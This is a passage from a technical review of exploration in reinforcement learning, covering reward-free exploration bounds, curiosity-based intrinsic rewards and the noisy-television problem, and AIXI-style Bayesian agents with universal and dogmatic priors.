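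This result is the best argument for the reward-free view. In the worst case, and at high accuracy, hiding the reward during exploration adds almost nothing to the amount of exploration needed. The extra factor of *S* is needed only to protect against rewards that happen to exploit errors in the data. An owner who makes a request without having studied the robot's records is unlikely to choose such a reward, so the guarantee without the factor of *S* is enough, and it doesn't require probabilities for what the request will be. An engineer who keeps adjusting the reward after seeing what the agent does with the same data may choose such a reward by accident, and so needs the guarantee that includes the factor of *S*.

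One weakness of the argument is that the saving has so far been proved only at accuracies much finer than 0.1. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm for a small class of rewards also needs up to *H*⁴*S*²*A*/ε episodes to learn how to explore. In the example that is 4 × 10⁹, as many as serving every reward would take. This second term falls below the first only when ε is less than 1/(*SH*), or 0.001. The corresponding term for Li and colleagues' algorithm is about 2.6 × 10¹⁷. Even the upper bound that Ménard and colleagues prove for a single known reward requires ε to be at most 1/*S*², or 0.0001.

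The comparison is also between worst cases. The bound for a known reward comes from environments where an agent has to explore almost everything even if it knows its reward. The room with ten fixtures is different, because a robot that knows the request can skip nine of the ten notices. In an environment like that, the informed agent can have a large advantage even though the worst-case bounds are equal.

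### Environments with shared structure

An environment described by camera images has far too many states for any of these bounds to be useful. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, study linear MDPs, in which the agent can generalise from one state to another. Each state-action pair comes with a known list of *d* numbers, its features φ(*s*, *a*), and the probability of each next state is a weighted sum of these features:

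*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = ⟨φ(*s*, *a*), μ(*s*′)⟩

The agent knows φ but has to learn the weights μ, which may differ from step to step. State-action pairs with similar features behave similarly, so the agent can predict what will happen for pairs it has never tried.

Wagenmaker and colleagues give an algorithm that serves every reward with about *d*²*H*⁵/ε² episodes when ε is small. They also prove that some linear MDPs require *d*²*H*²/ε² episodes even for a single reward that the agent knows from the start. Both bounds grow as *d*², so there is no counterpart to the extra factor of *S*. But they still differ by a factor of *H*³, which is 1,000 with ten steps per episode and exceeds the factor of 100 in the earlier example. Wagenmaker and colleagues expect better proofs to close this gap but leave that to later work.

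The need for extra exploration disappears in this class largely because even a single reward can require so much. In the hard case, the agent chooses a direction in *d*-dimensional space, and its chance of success depends on how closely that direction matches a hidden one. Even an agent that knows its goal must estimate all *d* coordinates to find a nearly optimal direction.

For a table of 100 states and 4 actions, the result doesn't remove the hundredfold gap between exploring for every reward and exploring for one. Such a table is a linear MDP with one feature for each state-action pair, so *d* is 400 and *d*² is 160,000. The bounds derived for tables have smaller factors, *S*²*A* = 40,000 for every reward and *SA* = 400 for one. The linear bound is useful when *d* is much smaller than the number of pairs, but the designer must then already know which features determine how the environment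 behaves.

### Even coverage and useful skills

Another approach is to make the agent spread its time evenly over the states. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, do this by maximising an entropy. If *d*(*s*) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state *s*, with later steps discounted, the entropy is

*H*(*d*) = −Σ *d*(*s*) log *d*(*s*)

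The entropy is highest, at log *S*, when the agent spends equal time in every state. The algorithm keeps a collection of policies and draws one at random for each run. It estimates how often this mixture visits each state and sets a reward that is higher for rarely visited states. It then finds a good policy for that reward and adds it to the collection with a small weight. Hazan and colleagues prove that repeating these steps brings the entropy as close to its maximum as desired, given a method that can approximately solve each planning problem.

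High entropy over state visits is a weak guarantee for an agent that may have to serve any reward. With 100 states, the maximum entropy is log 100, about 4.605. An agent that never enters one state and divides its time equally among the other 99 achieves log 99, about 4.595, but it has learned nothing about the state it skipped, which could hold all the reward.

Jin and colleagues calculated how accurate the optimisation would have to be to match their own coverage guarantee. They used the average of log *d*(*s*) as the objective, which penalises neglected states more heavily, and still needed an error of around 1/*S*. The number of episodes then grows as *S*⁵ instead of *S*², a millionfold increase for 100 states. Ridel and Cohen say the entropy method requires this many episodes, but Jin and colleagues claim only that this many are enough and allow that a sharper analysis might lower the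 number.

Adamczyk, Kamoski and Rahul V. (2026) make the optimisation easier in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*. Their method calculates a high-entropy policy by repeated updates, without running each candidate policy to count its visits. They prove that the method converges, and in deterministic grid worlds it explores about as well as methods that do run the policies. It still maximises entropy, so an agent can score well while missing a state.

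In skill discovery, an agent learns a set of policies in advance and adapts them once it has a reward. Many such methods choose skills that lead to recognisably different states. They do this by maximising the mutual information between the skill and the states it visits, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, prove that these methods don't learn an optimal skill for every possible reward. But they prove that the distribution over skills is an optimal starting point in that it minimises regret when an adversary chooses the reward.

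The positive result assumes a particular way of adapting to the reward, so it may not hold for other training methods. Its guarantee is also weaker than that of reward-free exploration, because the agent must still learn after it receives the reward. Like the theorems of Jin and colleagues, it uses the worst case over rewards instead of a prior. However, a strategy that is best in the worst case is often also Bayes-optimal for the least favourable prior, the one under which a Bayes-optimal agent does worst.

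### What the guarantees assume

The bounds for every reward assume that the agent can always tell which state it is in and has a complete list of the states before it starts. They also assume that the environment stays the same between exploration and planning, and that the agent can restart after every episode, as if someone repaired the lock in the closed room each time. Without restarts, one wrong key would prevent the agent from ever learning what an open box leads to. No agent can explore completely when choices are irreversible in this way.

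Exploration must also have no downside except the episodes it uses. Ménard and colleagues say that the agent is free to make mistakes while it explores. If the figure of 4 × 10⁹ episodes is taken at face value, a simulator that runs a million episodes per second would finish in a little over an hour, while a physical robot that needs a minute for each would take about 7,600 years. In a clinical trial, every episode would be a patient. The Bayes-optimal caterpillar stays on its weed when it would lose more on average by looking at the bush than it would gain. A reward-free algorithm never stops exploring for that reason, because the return during exploration doesn't count.

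Defenders of the approach can reply that all these conditions concern the environment. Where they hold, the theorems apply to every set of transition probabilities and every reward, and unlike the Bayesian view, they don't require anyone to say which rewards are likely. A designer who has a small enough environment and an accurate simulator that takes little compute can get a nearly optimal policy for each reward without a prior over rewards.

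The reply is less convincing about what "every reward" means. The theorems cover every reward that depends only on the listed states, the actions and the step. If the list leaves out whether the floor is dusty, the robot may be unprepared for a request to clean it. Adding ten independent yes-or-no facts to the description multiplies the number of states by 1,024 and the amount of exploration needed to serve every reward by about a million. A designer therefore has to leave most facts out, which means judging which ones a future reward might depend on. The theorems also limit the reward per step to 1, which allows the agent to ignore a state it can reach only once in a million episodes. Larger rewards can be scaled down to fit, but the permitted error ε then represents a larger loss in the original units.

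A designer can make both decisions without assigning probabilities to rewards. Probabilities are harder to avoid when the agent has too little time for complete coverage. If the robot can read only one notice, there is no reason in the theorems to prefer the label to the plate. To choose well, the robot needs to know how likely each request is.

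## The view that curiosity can be a goal in itself

The robot in the closed room needs to know how likely each request is only because it serves an owner. If its sole aim were instead to learn as much as possible about the room, it could compare the notices by how much it would learn from each, without considering the requests.

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proposes an agent whose goal is to explore its whole world optimally, without needing a teacher to hand out rewards. It doesn't have to trade exploration against exploitation, because it has nothing to exploit. Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, go further and argue that curiosity is enough to motivate all exploration, even in animals that also need food.

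Some evidence suggests that animals value information for its own sake. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi et al., 2025) cites experiments in which monkeys gave up juice to learn about future rewards, and people risked an electric shock to find out how a magic trick worked. These experiments show that curiosity can outweigh other motives, but not that following it is a good way to explore.

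### Five rewards for curiosity

An intrinsic reward either replaces the external reward in the agent's planning or adds to it. The five main kinds differ in what they reward.

Prediction error pays the agent for being wrong. If the agent's model gives the next state *s*′ a probability of *P̂*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), one version, called surprise, is

−log *P̂*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

With logarithms to base 2, an outcome with probability 1/2 gives a reward of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/16 gives 4 bits. When the observations are camera images, the reward is usually the squared distance between the predicted image and the real one, or between compressed descriptions of the two.

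Visit counts pay for novelty. Gruaz and colleagues use

−log [ (*C*(*s*) + 1/*N*) / (*T* + 1) ]

where *C*(*s*) is the number of visits to state *s*, *T* is the number of visits to all states, and *N* is the number of states. In an environment with 100 states, after 999 visits in total, a state that the agent has never entered earns 16.6 bits, and one that it has entered 100 times earns 3.3.

Learning progress, an idea that goes back to work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in the early 1990s, pays for improvement:

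error of the model before an update − error of the model after it

Information gain pays for a fall in uncertainty. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed it in 1956 as a measure of what an experiment is worth. If *w* is the agent's probability distribution over possible environments, the gain from an observation *e* after a history *h* is

Ent(*w*(· | *h*)) − Ent(*w*(· | *h*, *e*))

where Ent is the entropy. A single observation can have a negative gain, for example when it shakes a belief that the agent held with 90% confidence. The expected gain is never negative.

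Empowerment pays for control. It is the largest mutual information that the agent can create between its action *A* and the next state *S*′:

max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

A robot facing four buttons that open four different doors has an empowerment of 2 bits. If every button produces the same random mixture of outcomes, its empowerment is zero.

These drives differ most clearly once the agent has little left to learn. Gruaz and colleagues find that an agent seeking novelty then spreads its visits almost evenly, one seeking surprise settles where outcomes are most random, and one seeking empowerment stays where it has many reliable options. An agent seeking information gain has no reason to prefer any action, so it moves at random.

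### An agent that seeks only knowledge

*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes an agent whose only goal is to gain information. The agent starts with a countable set of possible environments and a prior over them. It plans many steps ahead and chooses the actions that maximise its total expected information gain about which environment it is in.

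The gains along a run add up to the entropy at the start minus the entropy at the end, so the agent gains nothing by learning the same thing again. In the closed room, the robot starts with four equally likely combinations of key and valve direction, or 2 bits of uncertainty. Reading each notice removes 1 bit. The robot reads both notices if it has time. If it can read only one, it is indifferent between them, whatever the owner is likely to want. A defender of the view would not call that a failure, since this robot doesn't work for the owner.

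Orseau and colleagues prove that the agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. An ordinary reward-seeker doesn't achieve this. The caterpillar that stays on its weed, for example, predicts its own future perfectly but never finds out about the bush. The difference arises roughly because, if an action would have different results in two environments the agent still considers likely, trying it would provide information, so the agent would have a motive to try it.

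They also prove that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. It does this by planning ahead. The robot could find out which key fits by trying one, and would gain the same 1 bit as from reading the label. But if the wrong key jammed the lock, it could never learn what was in the box, so a robot curious about the contents reads the label first. Avoiding traps is an advantage over the reward-free methods of the previous section, which rely on restarts.

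The drawback of making curiosity a goal in itself is that the agent ignores how useful information is. It gives a bit about something trivial the same weight as a bit that would save its life, which is why the information-seeker in Leike's bandit example keeps pulling a clearly useless arm.

### The noisy television

A television in the room shows one of sixteen random pictures each second, all equally likely. The robot knows this, so it has nothing to learn from watching. It can also read the label under the box. The table gives the expected reward in bits.

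| Action | Surprise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Read the label for the first time | 1 | 1 |
| Read the label again | 0 | 0 |
| Watch one picture on the television | 4 | 0 |

An agent that seeks surprise will watch a noisy television forever, which researchers call the noisy-television problem. Orseau's 2011 agent has this defect because it seeks observations to which it had assigned a low probability. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he says that the agent works only in deterministic environments and in others may "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

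The difference between the two columns follows from an identity. Let ν(*e*) be the probability that environment ν gives to observation *e*, and let ξ(*e*) be the average of these probabilities, weighted by the agent's beliefs *w*. Then

expected surprise = Σ *w*(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ξ) + Σ *w*(ν) · Ent(ν)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term is the expected information gain, which is positive only when the possible environments imply different predictions. The second term is the noise that would remain if the agent knew which environment it was in. For the label, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. For the television, the first is 0 and the second is 4. In a deterministic world the second term is always zero, so seeking surprise and seeking information are equivalent.

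*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared these agents in a maze on a ten-by-ten grid with one reward dispenser, which paid out with probability 0.75. In one set of runs, the agents knew everything except where the dispenser was. After finding it, the surprise-seekers stayed there because its random payouts were the only unpredictable thing left. The information-seeker wandered off at random and covered slightly more of the maze.

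Large neural networks make information gain hard to calculate, because the agent has to maintain a probability distribution over models of its environment. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use learning progress as a substitute. Their method, learning-progress monitoring, trains one network to predict the next observation and a second to predict how large an error the previous version of the first network would have made. The intrinsic reward is

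predicted log error of the previous version − log error of the current version

If training halves the error on some transition, the reward there is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. On a noisy television, the error is about as large after training as before, so the reward averages zero. The second network supplies an average because comparing the current error with that of a single earlier model can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something.

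Hou and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about how errors relate to probabilities, this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but the theorem doesn't establish that, because both results can hold even when a transition with more information gain earns less reward.

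The experiments support a narrower claim, that the method works well despite noise. One measures what share of 100 combinations of position and speed the agent reaches in Mountain Car, a simulation of a car in a valley. In the noisy version, one kind of action freezes the car and returns a random observation.

| Intrinsic reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
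| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Error in imitating a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |

Noise reduced exploration least with learning-progress monitoring, but four of the six other methods explored more without noise. Its lead in the noisy version is also uncertain, because its results varied by about 15 percentage points across only five runs. In a three-room maze, it reached the most states under both kinds of noise that Hou and colleagues tried, but another method reached slightly more without noise. The best choice among these rewards therefore depends on how much noise the designer expects, which is a judgement about the environment.

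### Valuing information by axioms

Peterson and Verstynen want a measure of information value that doesn't depend on reward or on any particular learning algorithm. They represent an agent's memory as a list of numbers and value an observation by how it changes that list. The value *E* has to satisfy four axioms:

- *E* varies continuously with the change in memory, and an observation that changes nothing has no value.
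- *E* is at its lowest when every number in memory changes by the same amount.
- *E* is never negative, even if the agent later regrets what it learned.
- If the same observation keeps recurring, *E* falls below some threshold η in finite time.

The threshold η represents boredom. The agent stops attending to an observation once its value drops below η, which is meant to stop it from getting stuck on the noisy television. For an agent that also needs reward, they propose following curiosity or reward, whichever currently has the higher expected value. They prove that this is optimal if the agent's objective is the sum, over all steps, of the larger of *E* and the reward.

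In their simulations, which used a Bayesian information gain for *E*, the rule matched or beat seven other ways of exploring on several bandit problems. Most of the gains were small, except on a bandit whose rewards fell misleadingly for the first twenty steps, where the other agents did little better than chance. The curious agent also did markedly better when Peterson and Verstynen averaged over all settings of each agent's parameters. That result is more interesting, because a designer who doesn't know the task can't tune the parameters to it.

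The axioms themselves are less convincing. Suppose the robot's memory holds only its probabilities for the two keys. Reading "red" changes them from ½ and ½ to 1 and 0. Both numbers change by ½, so by the second axiom the label has the lowest possible value, although its information gain is 1 bit. If the memory also holds two entries for the valve, which stay the same, the axiom no longer applies, so the value of reading the label depends on what else the robot stores. The list of axioms has also changed between versions of the work. Peterson and Verstynen (2019) gave five axioms.

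A second difficulty is that the axioms don't fix a unit. If *E* satisfies them, so does 10*E* with a higher threshold, yet the agent has to compare *E* with reward. Suppose the robot finds an untried hatch of the kind described earlier, and its prior for the payout probability is Beta(1, 1). One try has an expected information gain of 0.28 bits, or 0.19 with natural logarithms. If a reward of 0.25 is on offer elsewhere and η is zero, the robot explores when it uses bits and takes the reward when it uses natural logarithms. Peterson and Verstynen conjecture that reward and information are equally important for survival, but that doesn't determine how many bits equal one berry. The agent needs an exchange rate only because it also seeks reward, and the right rate depends on what the information will be good for.

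### Six drives in many environments

If curiosity is a means to an end, different drives can be compared by how well they achieve that end. Gruaz and colleagues made this comparison on an unusually large scale, simulating agents that sought novelty, surprise, information gain or empowerment. They also simulated one agent that sought unlikely transitions while keeping its own actions varied, and another that sought states that are hard to reach from most places.

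Most of their environments had 100 states, arranged as rooms joined by corridors. Some had a "sink" room that was easy to enter and hard to leave, some had a "source" room with exits to distant places, and some had a room where actions had partly random results. Gruaz and colleagues produced 135 classes of environment by varying the branching of the corridors and the number and size of the rooms. They scored each agent on how quickly it discovered all the states, how accurate its model became, and how evenly it spread its visits.

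No drive was best everywhere. Averaged over the 135 classes, information gain ranked first for discovery and accuracy, and novelty ranked first for even visits. The ranking also depended on the layout. Novelty was among the best drives for discovering states when the corridors formed a single line leading away from a sink, but among the worst when they branched like a tree. A novelty-seeker sometimes heads for a state it knows to be rare instead of trying an untested action, so it misses parallel branches. An information-seeker tries every action, which helps in a tree but repeatedly sends it into the sink when many actions lead there. Surprise-seekers lingered in the random room. Empowerment did badly throughout, because an agent that hasn't yet learned what its actions do in unfamiliar places estimates that it has no control there and avoids them.

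Gruaz and colleagues then added novelty and information gain together:

reward = α · information gain + (1 − α) · novelty

With α at 0.5 or 0.75, this agent was almost always about as good as the best single drive on all three objectives. It also did well when a random state held an outside reward. In one version of that test, the agent explored for 2,000 steps without reward and then learned where the reward was.

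Someone who thinks exploration depends on a prior over tasks can cite the first set of results, in which the best drive changed with the environment and the purpose. Gruaz and colleagues conclude that no claim about optimal curiosity means much without justified assumptions about the structure of the environment. An advocate of curiosity can cite the mixture, a fixed formula that an agent can use with little loss even when it doesn't know its environment or its purpose.

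Both readings fit the data, but the second needs more qualification. "Close to the best" means close to the best of the six drives, and the comparison didn't include a Bayes-optimal agent. Gruaz and colleagues also tuned the randomness of each agent's choices separately for each objective and class of environment, which gave the agents some help that a general explorer would lack. Every environment came from one generator, with rewards equally likely to appear in any state. The result is therefore that the mixture does well on average under a broad prior over that family, which doesn't show that it would do well in a room where trying one wrong key jams the lock.

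### A drive without a reward still has a prior

Information gain is defined without reference to reward, but an agent needs a probability distribution over environments to calculate it. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) defines knowledge-seeking agents as maximising information gain with respect to such a distribution. Orseau and colleagues present their agent's ability to work with any countable set of environments and any prior over them as a strength, but someone has to supply both the set and the prior.

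The choice affects what the agent does. Take the untried hatch again, with the three priors from the two-pull example.

| Prior for the hatch | Expected surprise of one try | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
| Beta(1, 1) | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| Beta(10, 10) | 1 bit | 0.04 bits |

All three robots expect a token half the time. Suppose each could instead read a label, and is already 90% sure that it says "red". Reading the label has an expected gain of 0.47 bits. To learn the most from its next action, the first robot should try the hatch, and the other two should read the label. The robots therefore disagree about what is worth finding out, even though none of them has a reward.

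Aslanides and colleagues saw the same effect in their maze. When the agents knew the layout and were unsure only which of 100 positions held the dispenser, they could gain at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of information. The information-seeker had no reason to explore further once it found the dispenser. With a prior that also left the walls and the number of dispensers open, it continued past the dispenser and saw more than 90% of the maze.

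The assumptions behind the other drives are harder to see. Learning progress depends on what a network can learn. A television showing the digits of π in order is noise to most networks, but its next digit is easy to predict for a network that can calculate π. Visit counts depend on which observations the designer treats as the same state. If the state includes the picture on the television, every new picture counts as novel. A designer who gives up the reward has removed the prior over tasks, but still has to specify which worlds the agent might be in.

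## The view that a broad enough prior makes exploration general

A designer who can't tell which environments the agent might be in can choose a prior that gives some weight to every environment a computer could simulate. This prior leaves out the true environment only if no computer could simulate it. The agent can then decide how to explore by the ordinary Bayesian calculation, and nobody has to list its tasks in advance.

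The prior still has to favour some environments over others, because if all were equally likely, no way of exploring would beat any other on average. Advocates of this view favour simple environments.

### A prior over every computable environment

Ray Solomonoff proposed the universal prior in 1964 for predicting sequences. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it to agents that act, and called the resulting agent AIXI.

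The construction starts with a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. An environment is a program for this machine that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Environment ν gets the prior weight

*w*(ν) = 2^(−*K*(ν))

where *K*(ν), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million, and every ten extra bits divide the weight by about a thousand. Because the programs also produce the rewards, this is a prior over tasks.

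AIXI predicts with the mixture ξ, the average of all these environments weighted by *w*. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule and follows the Bayes-optimal policy, as the robot in the closed room did with eight tasks. No computer can do this exactly with all computable environments, so AIXI serves only as a standard for other agents.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents the case for AIXI. The agent explores when it expects the information to be useful and stops once it is sure enough of its environment. A novelty bonus does not produce this behavior. AIXI doesn't earn the most reward in every environment, but no other agent earns more on average under the universal prior. Its two ingredients, Bayes' rule and a preference for simplicity, can also be justified without referring to any particular task. Suppose the robot has been in many rooms where the labels were accurate. In most of the shortest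 programs that fit this history, labels are accurate, so the robot has a good reason to read the label in the next room, even though no designer told it about labels.

The prior depends on which universal machine the designer picks, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. This choice hardly matters for prediction. Any universal machine can run another's programs through a translator of fixed length, so the two priors differ by at most a constant factor. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that theorists therefore usually treat the choice of machine as insignificant. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence of bits, the number of errors is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity, and changing the machine adds only a constant to this bound.

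### What AIXI may never learn

Part of this success carries over to agents that act. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, cite a proof that AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value as AIXI follows that policy. The proof doesn't cover actions that AIXI never takes, and Laurent Orseau has shown that AIXI fails to become optimal in some computable environments.

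Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, use a much smaller prior to illustrate the difficulty. An agent has two buttons. The first always gives a reward of ½. The second either gives 0 before some unknown step *i* and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a probability of ½ to the second button giving 0 forever and 1/(2(*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)) to each possible *i*, which is ¼ for step 0 and 1/12 for step 1. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 forever has a value of 1.

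Pressing only the first button is worth 0.5. Trying the second button at step 0, and going back to the first if it fails, is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

so the agent should explore. But suppose it presses the second button at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the button will ever pay is now 1/103. Even if one more press were sure to reveal it, that press would be worth at most

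(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5. The agent never presses the button again. If the button in fact starts paying at step 1,000, the agent earns half of what it could for the rest of time, while predicting its own rewards perfectly.

A Bayesian can accept this outcome, since the agent made the best choice at every step given what it knew. The prior in this example is fairly harmless because it leads the agent to try the button before giving up, but under some universal priors the agent would never try it.

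### The dogmatic prior

Leike and AIXI's inventor, Hutter, prove that for any computable policy π, there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows π as long as π's expected reward stays above a small number ε. They call this a dogmatic prior.

To build the prior, they start with any universal mixture ξ and add one environment, ν. As long as the agent does what π would do, ν behaves exactly like ξ. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives it a reward of 0 from then on, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new mixture is

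ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The weights don't have to add up to 1, but rescaling them to do so gives ν a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ a weight of ε/(1 + ε). The mixture still includes ξ, so every computable environment still has some weight, and the new prior is as universal as the old one.

The two hatches in the wall of the closed room drop a token with probabilities 0.4 and 0.7. Let π be the policy of always using the worse hatch, and let ε be 0.1. The threatening environment then has a weight of 10/11, or about 0.909. The table shows the robot's calculation once it has learned how often the worse hatch drops a token.

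| Action | Value if the threat is real | Value if it isn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep using the worse hatch | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Try the better hatch | 0 | 1 at most | 0.091 at most |

The robot stays with the worse hatch. It would stay even if the other one dropped a token every time.

More experience doesn't help. While the robot obeys π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. After a million tokens, the threat still has a weight of 0.909. Only disobeying could refute it, and the robot never disobeys. In sequence prediction, a bad hypothesis eventually makes a wrong prediction and loses weight, but ν is wrong only about actions the robot doesn't take.

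The machine that defines this prior can be very close to an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter calculate that it needs at most −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, to run the ordinary machine's programs, which is 4 bits for ε = 0.1. In sequence prediction, 4 extra bits could add only a few errors, but here they determine whether the robot ever explores.

They describe another universal prior for agents with a limited lifetime of *m* steps. Each program on the prior's machine begins with *m* random bits, which the machine uses to scramble the agent's first *m* actions. Every action is then equally likely to have any given effect, so all policies have the same expected reward and AIXI has no reason to prefer one over another.

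These priors undermine the usual arguments that AIXI is optimal. One argument uses Legg-Hutter intelligence, which scores a policy by its average reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses the same prior as the agent. But with a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original test, and a policy of doing nothing can score close to the maximum on a suitably chosen test. A dogmatic AIXI can also do worse than guessing when predicting a sequence, getting only a third of the bits right instead of half.

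A weaker standard, Pareto optimality, requires only that no other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. Every policy meets it, because for each policy there is a computable environment that rewards it and punishes other policies. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of universal machine, although it may still be a gold standard.

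The theorem no longer guarantees that the agent follows π if π's expected reward falls below ε, because the agent then has little to lose and may deviate. The threat of hell also doesn't deter exploration if every environment in the prior is an MDP in which the agent can always return to any state. For that class, Bayes-optimal agents that look further and further ahead do become optimal. Dogmatic priors are a danger when some mistakes might be permanent, and a prior over every computable environment always includes that possibility.

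### Making the agent explore more

Leike and Hutter trace the failure to a lack of exploration. A discounting agent has to start collecting reward early, before it has observed enough to outweigh its prior. One remedy is to make it explore more than the Bayes-optimal policy would.

Such remedies are meant to achieve asymptotic optimality. An agent has this property if, in every environment in the class, the gap between its expected future return and the best still possible shrinks to zero. The strong version requires this with probability 1. Optimality in mean requires the expected gap to shrink to zero, and the weak version requires only that the average gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero.

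| Agent | How it explores | Guarantee in computable environments |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Acts on an environment drawn from the posterior | Optimal in mean |
| BayesExp | Seeks information in bursts while it expects to gain enough | Weakly optimal |
| Inq | Seeks information on random expeditions of every length | Strongly optimal |

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves the result for Thompson sampling. In this version, the agent draws an environment, follows the best policy for it until discounting makes the remaining future count for almost nothing, and only then draws again.

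Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the intuition by sorting the environments the agent might draw into three groups. Some have a best policy that also works well in the true environment, so drawing them does no harm. In others, the best policy earns more than any policy can in the true environment, and the agent discovers this by following it. The rest predict too little reward, and they lose weight when the agent earns more than predicted. The true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent continues to draw it from time to time.

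This is enough to overcome a dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.1, about one draw in eleven comes from outside the threatening environment. Eventually one of these draws leads the robot to try the better hatch, and if no punishment follows, the threat is permanently refuted.

The guarantee is consistent with the closed room, where Thompson sampling never reads the label and opens the box only half the time. Asymptotic optimality compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current situation. Once the wrong key has jammed the lock, no policy can open the box, so none can do better than the agent. Leike and colleagues also show that the agent's average regret per step goes to zero, but they have to assume that it can recover from its mistakes to do so.

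Thompson sampling can also explore far too much. In one of their examples, adapted here to 101 arms, the first arm always pays 0.99, one of the others pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first arm forever and loses 1 unit of reward over 100 rounds. Thompson sampling tries the other arms until it finds the best one, and loses about 50.

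Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, obtain the strongest guarantee by adding curiosity to AIXI. Their agent, Inq, usually takes the action with the highest expected reward. At each step, however, it may begin an expedition, the *m*-step plan from which it expects to learn most about its environment, or take the next step of one it could have begun earlier. It does each of these with probability

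min { 1/(*m*²(*m* + 1)), η × expected information gain }

where η is a constant. The cap is 1/2 for a one-step expedition and 1/12 for each step of a two-step one. Inq decides afresh at every step, so it draws both steps of a particular two-step expedition with a probability of at most 1/144. If it committed itself to long expeditions instead, its expected return would keep plunging.

The proof works because Inq's prior has finite entropy, so there is only a limited amount of information to gain. As the agent gains this information, the expected gain from every expedition goes to zero, and so does its probability of exploring. By then no course of action would give it much information, so it can predict the results of all of them, including those it doesn't take. The result requires a horizon that doesn't keep growing, such as the one geometric discounting gives. It holds for any prior of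 finite entropy that gives the true environment some weight, so a bad prior that meets these conditions can only delay learning.

Like AIXI, Inq cannot be computed when its prior covers all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation in grid worlds with a single reward dispenser, averaging results over 50 runs. On a ten-by-ten grid, it did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a twenty-by-twenty grid, it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling, probably because Thompson sampling often drew a world whose dispenser was beyond the reach of its six-step planner and then moved at random. These tests cover only small worlds where no mistake is fatal and good exploration mostly means visiting new squares.

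### Why guaranteed learning is dangerous

An agent that can't rule out any computable environment has to try a great many things to be sure of becoming optimal. In their 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues prove that this much exploration is ruinous. Their theorem assumes that the agent can't reach a "heaven" in the true environment, a state of near-maximal reward that lasts forever. Under that assumption, for an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

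An agent's destruction becomes inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent no longer has recurring and recognisable opportunities to bring it about with more than some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world that can't destroy itself must have lost much of its normal capacity, since even a pen gives a person the means to do serious harm.

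For the proof, suppose that the agent keeps meeting some situation, such as standing in front of a third hatch, and has put its arm inside exactly five times. In some computable environment consistent with everything it has seen, a sixth try leads to a heaven, where reward is maximal forever. Never trying again would be a permanent and serious mistake there. An agent that must become optimal in every computable environment therefore has to try a sixth time, and by the same reasoning a seventh, and so on without end.

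If each try has a 1/1,000 chance of destroying the robot, it has about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand tries and a 0.005% chance of surviving ten thousand. Its chance of surviving forever is zero unless it loses access to the hatch. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents and note that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all behave this way even if a heaven exists.

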